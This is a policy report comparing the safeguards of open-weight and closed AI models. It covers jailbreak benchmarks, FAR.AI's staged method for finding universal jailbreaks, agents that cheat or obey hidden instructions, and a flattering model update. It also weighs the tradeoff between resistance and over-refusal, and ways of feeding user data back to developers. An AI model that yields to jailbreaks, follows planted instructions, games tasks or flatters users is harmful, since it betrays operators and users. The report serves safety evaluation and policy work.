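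These results suggest that much of the gap in refusals comes from safeguards around the model, while the gap in agents' behaviour looks more like a difference in training. Olmo's scores on Ai2's tests also indicate that open-weight developers can do well on familiar requests without a large product. They have more trouble stopping agents from cheating or obeying hidden instructions.

A business that hosts an open-weight model for its staff can add a classifier such as Mistral's Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Neither CAISI nor Artificial Analysis tested open-weight models with such additions, so their results may understate the protection a careful operator can achieve. But anyone who holds the weights, including an attacker, can remove a model's trained refusals, however much data was used to tune it.

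### How the gap compares with the lag in capability

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail in hacking ability by finding the closed model each one matches and comparing their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

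The lag was longer on attacks that require sustained planning. AISI had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and, unlike well-protected networks, they have no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms.

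The overall lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without the same safeguards. The open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model.

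Nobody has measured the safety gap in months as carefully as AISI measured the capability gap. AISI could calculate that lag because it gave the same tasks to older and newer models. The safety comparisons from 2026 used different prompts and models, so a change in results from one to the next may reflect the test rather than a change in safeguards.

Z.ai has shown some signs of progress. Its GLM-5.2 was more cautious about biology than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, and harder to hijack. The company also became more careful about releasing its models. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 it announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Security partners vetted by Z.ai examined the model before the company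 released the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks is short compared with a capability lag of several months, and a delay makes the weights safer only if the developer changes them in response to what it finds.

Closed models have also been improving. On Gray Swan's cheating test, the best open-weight model cheated about as often as Claude Opus 5, while the newer Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. That would put the best open-weight model roughly one generation behind Anthropic's models, though the margins of error make this a loose estimate.

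The evidence therefore shows that open-weight models are catching up in hacking ability, but not that their safeguards are catching up too. Gray Swan could answer this better by running its private tests on each new release and recording when an open-weight model matches the score of an earlier closed one.

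## Is the lack of user feedback what causes the difference?

In the published results, developers with more users don't consistently have stronger safeguards, as they would if user feedback were what made models safe. Safeguards differ enormously among companies with large user bases, and a company's open-weight and closed models sometimes score about the same.

Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret. A company with a popular chatbot usually also has more money, staff, lawyers and critics than a university group, and any of these could improve its safeguards. User feedback helps only if the company searches it for failures, decides to fix them and finds a fix that works.

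### Developers compared by number of users

Three sets of tests allow a rough comparison. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) gave 121 models the same tests of safety, security and privacy, including three established kinds of jailbreak. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, ranks models by how well they resist common attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the non-profit FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break the safeguards of leading closed models.

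The second column is a rough judgement, because companies don't publish comparable user figures. A dash means that there is no result.

| Developer | Users of its own products | Weights of the models listed | Jailbreak score out of 100 (Deniz and colleagues) | Rank in August 2026 (F5 Labs) | Cost to break (Timm and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very many | Closed | GPT-5: 90.2 | – | GPT-5.6 Sol: did not break |
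| Google | Very many | Closed | Gemini 3: 70.3 | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $278 |
| Meta | Very many | Open | Llama 3.3 70B: 47.8 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Many | Closed | Claude 4.5: 98.5 | Top four places | Claude Fable 5: did not break |
| xAI | Many | Closed | Grok 4: 73.2 | Grok 4.5: last | Grok 4.5: $58 |
| Alibaba | Many | Open | Qwen3.5-27B: 99.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Many | Open | R1: 51.8 | V4-Pro: 22nd of 31 | – |
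| Z.ai | Many | Open | – | GLM-5.2: 24th of 31 | – |
| NVIDIA | Few | Open | – | Nemotron 3 Ultra: 5th | – |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all serve huge numbers of people, yet their models' jailbreak scores range from 47.8 to 90.2. Part of this range reflects model age, since OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 51.4. OpenAI could have improved because it had more time to learn from ChatGPT. But Anthropic and xAI both have many users and closed models, and F5 Labs placed them at opposite ends of its ranking.

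NVIDIA has few chatbot users, and its Nemotron 3 Ultra came fifth, just behind Anthropic's four models. Ubicloud also found it close to Claude Opus 4.8 on refusals and jailbreaks. However, a different NVIDIA model was the weakest of 26 in Gray Swan's November contest, where people invented new attacks. A developer that trained on public attacks and had no source of new ones might produce these results. This is some of the better evidence that missing feedback matters, although it compares two different models. The new attacks also came from contestants seeking prizes, and NVIDIA could pay for such attacks without having any users.

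Rankings can also change faster than user numbers. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later placed xAI's Grok 4.7 third, only a few versions after Grok 4.5 had come last. Comparing scores across months is less reliable than comparing ranks within one month. F5 Labs (2026) scored Grok 4.3 at 16.25 in July, but its August edition lists the model at 70.28, so the scoring had probably changed.

All three columns of results measure resistance to attack. Conversation logs should help most with everyday failures, such as bad advice to someone in distress, and a developer could reduce those failures without ranking higher in this table. The table is therefore evidence against the idea that the number of users determines safety in general, but it doesn't show whether feedback helps with ordinary use.

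### Four closed models under the same attacks

FAR.AI's comparison is useful because all four of its main models are closed and come from companies with plenty of users. Timm and colleagues tested them in stages:

1. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. These can combine in more than 100 million ways.
2. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.
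3. They tried every combination on 40 harmful requests, eight from each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.
4. If a combination worked on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 more. Those that passed again faced all 72 requests for that area.
5. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

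Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's 500 combinations included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None worked universally on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the true rate for these two models could still be as high as about 0.3%, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak.

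A shortage of users cannot explain the two weak results. xAI even trained its safety filters on a mix of synthetic data and production data from its users, according to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of plain requests that broke its policy and at most 2% of jailbroken ones, though the jailbreaks may have been easy to recognise. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, a later model, so those results don't contradict xAI's figures, but they do show that collecting and using production data doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

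Google and xAI also didn't need their users' conversations to find these weaknesses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that already had a defence.

FAR.AI attacked each complete service, including any filters around the model, so the results may reflect system-level safeguards more than safety tuning. It did not test attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Its automated judges also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified in a sample, so the true counts could be higher.

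The same problem appears among open-weight developers with large products. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request, but a public attack made for its predecessor worked on it. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused almost every plain harmful request but complied with most when attacked.

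Yet in tests by Maple and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the older Kimi K2.6 were two of the three models that became safer under attack. Those tests used different attacks, and their automated judge wrongly marked 38% of safe answers as unsafe when checked against human labels. Both findings could still be right, because a model can resist many known kinds of attack and have a serious weakness to another.

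### Failures that came to light after release

The best evidence for the value of user feedback would be a failure that a closed developer found only in live use and then fixed, but that open-weight models still have. A clear example is hard to find.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to restrict access by foreign nationals. F5 Labs reports that the order followed research at Amazon on a way to make the model write exploit code. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model worldwide for 18 days. It then retrained a safety classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Open-weight models still do similar work, and GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks.

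But researchers found this weakness, apparently without using the conversation logs of ordinary users. Outsiders can study an open-weight model in the same way and report what they find. Anthropic's main advantage was that it could respond by withdrawing the model and changing the system around it.

OpenAI's flattering update and calculator hacking are better examples of faults that appeared in a live product, but there is little evidence on whether today's open-weight models have either fault more often than closed ones. It would be fairly easy to compare them directly on calculator hacking, since public WildChat prompts can trigger it.

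### The special case of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, but OpenAI also runs ChatGPT, which gives it user feedback. If other open-weight models are weak because their developers lack this feedback, gpt-oss should do better.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI used filters built for GPT-4o to remove harmful material, particularly material on hazardous biology, from the pretraining data. OpenAI then trained the models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before answering. It also trained them to put a host's instructions above a user's when the two conflict.

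The card's account of this training does not mention user conversations. User data did influence the testing, though. One set of tests consists of long, difficult conversations designed to resemble those in OpenAI's products. These are the percentages of answers that OpenAI's graders did not find unsafe:

| Kind of conversation | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and threats | 83.2% | 69.5% | 74.5% |
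| Intent to self-harm | 95.0% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 91.0% | 90.1% | 73.5% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 69.2% | 65.8% | 57.3% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 81.7% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| Unweighted average of all 11 categories | 88.2% | 82.6% | 81.2% |

The open-weight model therefore did better overall than two closed models that OpenAI had been serving to the public. It also resisted standard jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but it was worse at obeying a host's instructions when a user tried to override them. For example, it kept those instructions secret in 83% of tests, compared with 99% for o4-mini. This weakness matters in practice because many hosts rely on written instructions as a safeguard.

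Independent results are also good. Deniz and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a jailbreak score of 91.9, slightly better than GPT-5's 90.2, but it was much more likely to refuse harmless requests, scoring 72.4 for answering them compared with GPT-5's 87.9. Maple and colleagues found that jailbreaks raised the open model's rate of unsafe answers by only 3.3 percentage points.

This fits the theory that deployment-scale feedback helps, but it fits other theories equally well. gpt-oss also benefited from OpenAI's safety policies, experienced researchers and established training methods. Google's results make the explanation based on user numbers less convincing. Its open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 73.6 on jailbreaks, close to the 70.3 scored by its closed Gemini 3. Each company's open and closed models were within a few points of each other, while the two companies were roughly 20 points apart. Both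 companies have huge numbers of users, so the gap between them probably comes from how they train their models.

### Money, staff and time

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, attributes recent gains in jailbreak resistance to engineering investment. Davies reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so developers can't expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable. Timm and colleagues likewise attribute the strongest safeguards in their tests to more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

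A small developer may not be able to afford that work. Google can afford it, so a company's total budget matters less than how much of it goes to safeguards. Developers publish too little about their safety staff and spending for anyone to test this properly.

The training method can also matter more than a model's size. Deniz and colleagues found that safety and security scores improved little with size above about 4 billion parameters. One test measured how well models resist misleading changes to ordinary questions, and a form of distillation cut one base model's score on it from 56.9 to 2.6. The test does not measure refusals, but the drop shows that a change in training can have a large effect without any difference in user feedback.

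### Deciding to refuse less

Some developers may have weaker safeguards because they want their models to refuse less. xAI's basic policy is to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm (xAI, 2025). A model following this policy could answer a dangerous technical question if the user gives no reason for asking. xAI also has stricter safeguards for some subjects, so this policy does not explain all of Grok's results.

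Customers can reward a lack of refusals too. Fireworks AI, which sells access to DeepSeek V4 Pro, advertises in *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* that the model refused none of 840 security tasks. Its customers include people who need to test their own software, and more feedback from them might lead a developer to train its models to refuse even less often.

Deniz and colleagues found that models with higher jailbreak resistance tended to answer fewer harmless requests, with a moderate correlation of −0.39 that accounts for about 15% of the variation. Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 fit this pattern. Gemini 3 scored 70.3 for jailbreak resistance and 94.4 for answering harmless requests, while Claude 4.5 scored 98.5 and 82.3. But Claude 4.5 did better than Claude 3.5 on both measures, so developers can improve safeguards without making models refuse more harmless requests.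 A preference for fewer refusals is a good explanation for some of the gap, and better training must explain some of the rest.

### Priorities among harms

Developers have put the most effort into safeguards against some of the rarest problems. Davies found that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. If user feedback were the main influence, safeguards should be strongest against the problems users raise most. Hardly any users ask for help with biological weapons, so developers must have learned to prevent such help mainly through expert work and deliberate testing.

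A single company's priorities can also change between versions. On biology, ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3, or more. A general increase in feedback would be unlikely to improve only one area.

Governments can influence these priorities, as the American order about Claude Fable 5 shows. Different national priorities may also explain some differences between American and Chinese models, but the test results alone don't show how much of a difference comes from a government's influence and how much from a company's own choices.

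### Law, reputation and testing before release

Legal pressure probably matters, though companies under the same law still behave differently. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had broken its policy soon after publishing it in August 2025. Such a law can make companies follow their policies, but it doesn't by itself make those policies strict.

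Public criticism may have had more effect on xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched Grok 4 without a safety report, and that people soon found the model looking up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. Shortly before the launch, an earlier version had praised Adolf Hitler. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* now covers jailbreaks, refusals, child safety and self-harm. The company may have changed its practice because of the criticism, new laws or its own plans, and the timing can't show which.

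Users exposed Grok's faults, but better testing might have found them before release. A missing report doesn't prove that xAI did no tests. OpenAI published its tests of gpt-oss. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous a modified copy could become. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

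But testing has to cover the right situations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that closed models ranked differently when attackers could continue over several turns. A developer that tests only single prompts could therefore choose the wrong model to release. Logs would help by showing how people persist after a refusal, although red-teamers can also deliberately keep trying after one.

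The evidence that investment and deliberate priorities cause the difference is stronger than the evidence that user numbers do. Investment and priorities can explain differences between companies that all have many users, and between kinds of harm within one company. User feedback could still be an important cause of differences in everyday behaviour, where researchers have made fewer comparisons.

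### The missing experiment

A controlled experiment could separate feedback from a company's other advantages. It would work like this:

1. Take one pretrained model and make two copies.
2. Tune the first copy on public safety data.
3. Tune the second on the same data plus examples of failures from a company's recent production logs. Give the first copy an equal number of extra public examples, so that neither copy has more data.
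4. Use the same safety policy, annotators and training method for both. Otherwise a better judge or recipe could look like a benefit of the logs.
5. Test both on private attacks, on later conversations from ordinary users, and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The researchers should repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can give different results. In a stricter version, they would also release the first copy to users and collect its failures, since problems in an older model's logs may no longer matter.

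The number of test answers needed from each copy is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If attacks succeed 20% of the time against one copy and 15% against the other, about 900 attempts on each would be enough. If an everyday failure falls from 10 to 5 per 100,000 replies, the researchers would need about 470,000 replies from each. A small laboratory could run the test on attacks but would struggle to collect enough ordinary conversations.

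No published study seems to make this comparison. *AnswerCarefully* (2025) covers the half that uses public data. It added a public collection of Japanese safety examples to the tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model, and harmful answers became less common without making the model less useful on a general test. The safety test used 336 questions from the same collection, and no version of the model learned from production logs.

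Ai2 came close to testing the effect of user data when it left the WildChat conversations out of Tülu 3's training data, and the safety score rose slightly. But those were ordinary chats with older models, and Ai2 had not selected them to correct Tülu's failures, so we can learn little from this result about what a company could gain from its own logs.

Any company with both a widely used product and open-weight models, such as OpenAI or Alibaba, could run the experiment and publish the scores without publishing any user conversations.

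## Which arrangements could keep feedback flowing to open developers?

Hosting companies are the most promising source of new feedback for open developers, because they already receive conversations with open-weight models. Users can also donate their chats, and outside testers can look for faults before a release. Most of these arrangements are small or untested, and donated chats usually come from ChatGPT, not the open developer's own model. Even when feedback leads to a better model, people who downloaded the old one may never switch.

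### Conversations that users donate

A browser add-on can collect conversations from several chat sites. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, describe one that works on ChatGPT and on two common types of web page for trying out models:

1. The add-on copies each message, and any thumbs rating, to a database on the user's computer. A banner shows that it is recording and lets the user pause it.
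2. The user has 24 hours to rate or delete a conversation.
3. The add-on uploads whatever is left, and a program on the server removes names, addresses and phone numbers.
4. The researchers check the data and publish it in batches.

The ShareLM collection holds over 2.3 million conversations, but most come from existing datasets such as WildChat, and its add-on for donating chats had few users. Ten testers rated the installation step 4.8 out of 5 on average, so that was not the obstacle. They rated how often they used open models at only 2.7 out of 5, so even willing donors may have few relevant conversations to give. A developer can also offer a free chatbot in exchange for transcripts, as WildChat's researchers did, but then it has to pay for every answer.

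Other researchers ask for a person's whole chat history. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users who requested their histories and passed them on. Each received $5 for the conversations, so about 138,000 conversations cost $1,500, or roughly one cent each, before fees and staff time. The histories also show much longer use than WildChat does:

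| Average | All WildChat users | 300 of WildChat's heaviest users | 300 ChatGPT donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 1.8 | 418 | 461 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days between first and last use | 2 | 333 | 714 |

Donors wrote many of these messages before they knew about the study, so they had less reason to censor themselves than WildChat's users, who had to agree to publication first. Long histories can also show a danger that builds up over weeks. But 300 people are too few for the rarest problems. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% of users, fewer than one of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

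Many people decline to donate. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), about 27% of eligible people (767 of 2,884) completed the study and handed over their ChatGPT history, and all of them were experienced at taking part in paid research. Donors can also differ from other users in ways that matter for safety. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that more intensive Character.AI users were less likely to share their logs, as were people with higher well-being. A developer relying on donors might therefore see too little of the heaviest use.

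Privacy limits how widely researchers share donated data. Karnam and colleagues do not share theirs and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, removed names and contact details on the donor's device. Its researchers published each conversation's topic, purpose, language and month, with the donor's age, gender and country, but will not release the text. Developers cannot train a chatbot on these labels, but they could use them to correct for WildChat's skewed mix of users.

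All these histories show what people ask ChatGPT. To see how its own model would answer, an open developer has to obtain the text and run the prompts through that model. The right of access should also work for the hosted chatbots of companies such as DeepSeek, at least for users in Europe. It doesn't help when someone runs a model on a private machine, because no company holds a copy of the conversations.

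### What hosts could send back

Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that whoever serves a model could collect the conversations, so users wouldn't have to install anything. The size of the leading open-weight models makes this more practical. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, and according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), even the most compressed copy takes up 217 GB. Most people will therefore use it through a host or an employer with its own servers.

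In 2023, Hugging Face's chat site, HuggingChat, could by default share users' conversations with the developers of the model that had answered. Users could switch this off.

A host could also return only counts of unsafe replies. Suppose it handled a million replies, and unsafe help with self-harm was as common as in GPT-5.4's real traffic, at 3.7 cases per 100,000. A perfect grader would find about 37 cases on average, and usually between 25 and 49. The developer would notice if an update tripled the rate, but would need some of the flagged conversations to find out what had gone wrong.

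Hosts have little reason to grade replies and return logs to developers. Grading costs money, and many customers want their conversations deleted. Mozilla lists zero data retention, a promise not to keep customers' data, among the features that closed providers offer as standard and open ones often lack. If hosts of open models start offering it, they will have fewer logs to return.

A developer can use its licence to put pressure on hosts. GLM-5.3's licence requires some hosts to pass a security review by Z.ai before commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The rule applies to companies that sell access to models and, with their affiliates, earn more than $10 billion in twelve months. KIberblick doesn't mention a duty to return logs, but another developer could use its licence to ask for monthly counts and flagged cases.

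The revenue threshold would exempt small hosts, but a small, careless host may attract more abuse than a large one. Licences are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. A clause aimed at a few large, well-known hosts should be easier to enforce than one aimed at everyone who downloads the weights.

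A developer can also collect feedback before other hosts have the model. Z.ai let people use GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, under the name Ox Alpha, which quickly became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai revealed the model's identity when it published the weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). During such a trial, the developer controls every copy and, if the terms allow logging, can study real conversations while there is still time to retrain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends releasing models in stages partly for this reason.

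### Learning from conversations without collecting them

Some people and companies will not let their conversations leave their own machines. Federated learning trains on such data where it is. For preference data it could work like this:

1. The developer sends a small reward model to each participating phone or company server.
2. The device works out how the reward model's weights should change to predict the choices its own users made between answers.
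3. If the change is larger than a set limit, the device shrinks it, so that nobody has too much influence.
4. The device sends back the change but not the conversations. A central server averages thousands of changes, adds random noise and updates the reward model.
5. After many rounds, the developer uses the reward model to train the chatbot as usual.

Google has used federated learning for word prediction on phone keyboards, which is a much smaller task than judging a chatbot's answers.

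The limit and the noise are necessary because a change in the weights can reveal something about the text behind it. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about how much it can reveal. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, one person's data can make any outcome at most 2.72 times as likely, so an observer can learn little from the result about whether that person took part.

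For a simple vote, a developer can calculate the loss of accuracy exactly. Suppose 70% of users prefer the careful paracetamol answer to a refusal. Each phone reports its owner's real choice with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = 1, about 73% of reports are true, and the careful answer gets 59% of the reported votes. The developer can correct for the known rate of false reports to recover the 70% figure, but it needs about 5.4 times as many votes to be as precise as if every report were true. At ε = 3, which gives weaker privacy, it needs only about 1.3 times as many.

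Rare failures are much harder to count in this way. Suppose 4 users in 100,000 received unsafe help with self-harm, and every phone reports yes or no with the same chance of misreporting at ε = 1. The estimate would typically be off by about 300 people, so the four cases would be undetectable. If a trusted host counted the affected users and added noise once, to the total, the error would be 3 or less about 95% of the time. Private counts look practical for hosts, but they require users to trust the host with the raw conversations.

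Training a reward model on private data has a similar weakness, because the noise that hides one person's contribution can also hide a fault that only a few people encountered. The developer's staff also can't read the conversations, so they wouldn't see if users were teaching the reward model to penalize justified refusals.

### A shared channel for flaws

Companies with closed models already invite outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic runs a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible ways around Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. If a report is valid, Anthropic can change the safeguards for every user.

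An open developer can set up an inbox just as easily, but must also reach the hosts and the people who have published modified copies. A useful report would give the exact version, settings and instructions, and the steps to reproduce the fault. A shared register would let other developers test their own models for the same fault. This could prevent many repeated failures, since the public attack that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been made for its predecessor.

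Deciding when to publish a report of a fault is harder for open-weight models. A company with a closed model can fix the fault before researchers describe it, but some copies of an open-weight model will stay vulnerable however long researchers wait. Secrecy has limited value for jailbreaks that people use on their own copies, because they could remove the refusals by further training instead. It matters more for hidden instructions that hijack an agent, because the person running the model is the victim and would want to install a fix.

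Checking reports of flaws takes skilled people, and finding new flaws often takes prize money. OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss offered about $800 in prize money per entry. A small project could pay for a few dozen reports at that price, and those reports would be more useful if other developers shared theirs too.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August while it worked on the safeguards. It also planned to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

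ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin among the testers. Their trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. These flaws were in other people's software, so the count is strong evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, but it does not show how often the model refused to help an attacker or what Z.ai changed because of the tests. The model's public description, *GLM-5.3*, gives many capability scores but no safety results. KIberblick concluded that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved.

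A month later, a test by Anthropic, a competitor, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and a safeguarded Claude has protections that a downloaded model lacks, but GLM-5.3's failure rate is poor even without the comparison.

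The delay may still have helped, because the model could have been even easier to misuse on 14 August. Two weeks could be enough for a real change, since every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the stage in which a model learns to refuse. Z.ai could settle the question by running the same attacks on both versions and publishing the results.

Z.ai's safeguards also included screening requests and monitoring the model's work, but a downloaded copy lacks both. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not control how people used or modified the public weights.

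A company may lose some time and perhaps some customers to a delay, but a small developer may struggle to find testers. Security firms had good reason to work with GLM-5.3 because it found bugs for them. A modest university model offers them much less, so its developer would probably have to pay testers or rely on a government institute.

### Safety classifiers that hosts can share

A host can respond to a new danger faster than a developer can retrain a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral are open-weight classifiers that take a written rule as input along with the material they check. If people begin to disguise questions about lethal doses as scenes from a novel, a host can add a sentence to its rule the same day, and other hosts can copy it.

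According to The Next Web, Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size. Its smaller size should make it cheaper to run on every message, but a host still has to pay to run a second model. Young's tests also showed that open classifiers can do much worse on unfamiliar prompts than on public ones. If every host used the same classifier, a disguised prompt that got past it on one host could get past it on all of them.

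Shared classifiers could also make feedback more useful. If ten hosts each handled 100,000 replies, each would see about four cases of a failure as rare as unsafe help with self-harm. A developer could learn more by adding up their counts, but the total would mean very little unless the hosts used the same classifier and the same definition of harm.

### Corrections that reach only some copies

None of this feedback protects anyone until a corrected model replaces the faulty one. A hosted product can switch all its users at once, but a downloaded copy stays as it is until its owner replaces it. If a share s of all use has moved to the new version, the overall failure rate is

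p = s · p_new + (1 − s) · p_old

Suppose a correction halves the rate of a failure from 20 to 10 cases per 100,000 replies, but only 40% of use moves to the new version. The overall rate falls to 16, a drop of a fifth.

Public data does not show how quickly people switch models. Casper and colleagues reported in March 2026 that gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, still had more than 3 million downloads a month, but download counts do not show who had stopped using it. According to Özcan and colleagues, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The other five were older or of another kind.

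Modified copies further slow the spread of fixes. In early September 2026, soon after GLM-5.3's release, its page on Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones, along with about 410,000 downloads in a month. Z.ai can correct its own model, but somebody has to remake each modified version to include the correction. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and the owners of those models have no interest in a safer version.

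Ordinary users may put off updates because of the work and risk involved. In Mozilla's survey, 24% of developers named maintenance and updates as a challenge of working with open models. A new version can break instructions that a business has already tested, and a correction that only improves safety gives the business little reason to take that risk. Developers could encourage updates by including safety corrections in releases that people want for other reasons, and by publishing small fixes that change as little else as possible. Hosts can also help by switching their default version, which updates all customers who have not chosen a particular one.

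### Paying for feedback and protecting the people in it

Governments already support projects such as Apertus and compar:IA, and a programme for donating conversations would be a modest addition. Paying 10,000 people $5 each would cost $50,000. If they used ChatGPT as much as the donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, they would supply about 4.6 million conversations.

Recruitment would be harder than those figures suggest. If 27% of eligible people agreed, the programme would have to approach about 38,000 people. It would also need staff to remove personal details, answer deletion requests and keep the data secure for years. A grant that pays only for collection would not cover most of this work. Having too few people to run a project can hurt it even when it has plenty of contributors, as happened with OpenAssistant.

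Privacy law requires careful handling of donated conversations. Health was the most common topic in the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, at 10.1%, and the GDPR gives health information special protection. A conversation may also describe a relative or colleague who never consented. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare illness and a small town can together identify someone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn their users that if a donor changes their mind after publication, the researchers can delete their own copy but not everyone else's. Developers who release open weights can't recall them either.

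One compromise is to let approved developers test models on donated conversations inside a secure system and take away only the scores and a few checked examples, though this would give up some openness. Another option is to let donors keep a say in how people use their data. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A similar licence for chat logs could permit safety research and forbid advertising, though it would be hard to enforce once copies had spread.

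### What the rules require after release

The EU's code of practice is voluntary and, for open weights, focuses mostly on work before release. But the AI Act behind it requires developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, even if they publish the weights. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which is more than most small open projects use.

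American policy has been less settled. According to The Next Web in August 2026, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' cyber risks covered certain closed models but reportedly not open ones. Axios reported that month that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. None of these steps required open-weight developers to monitor their models after release.

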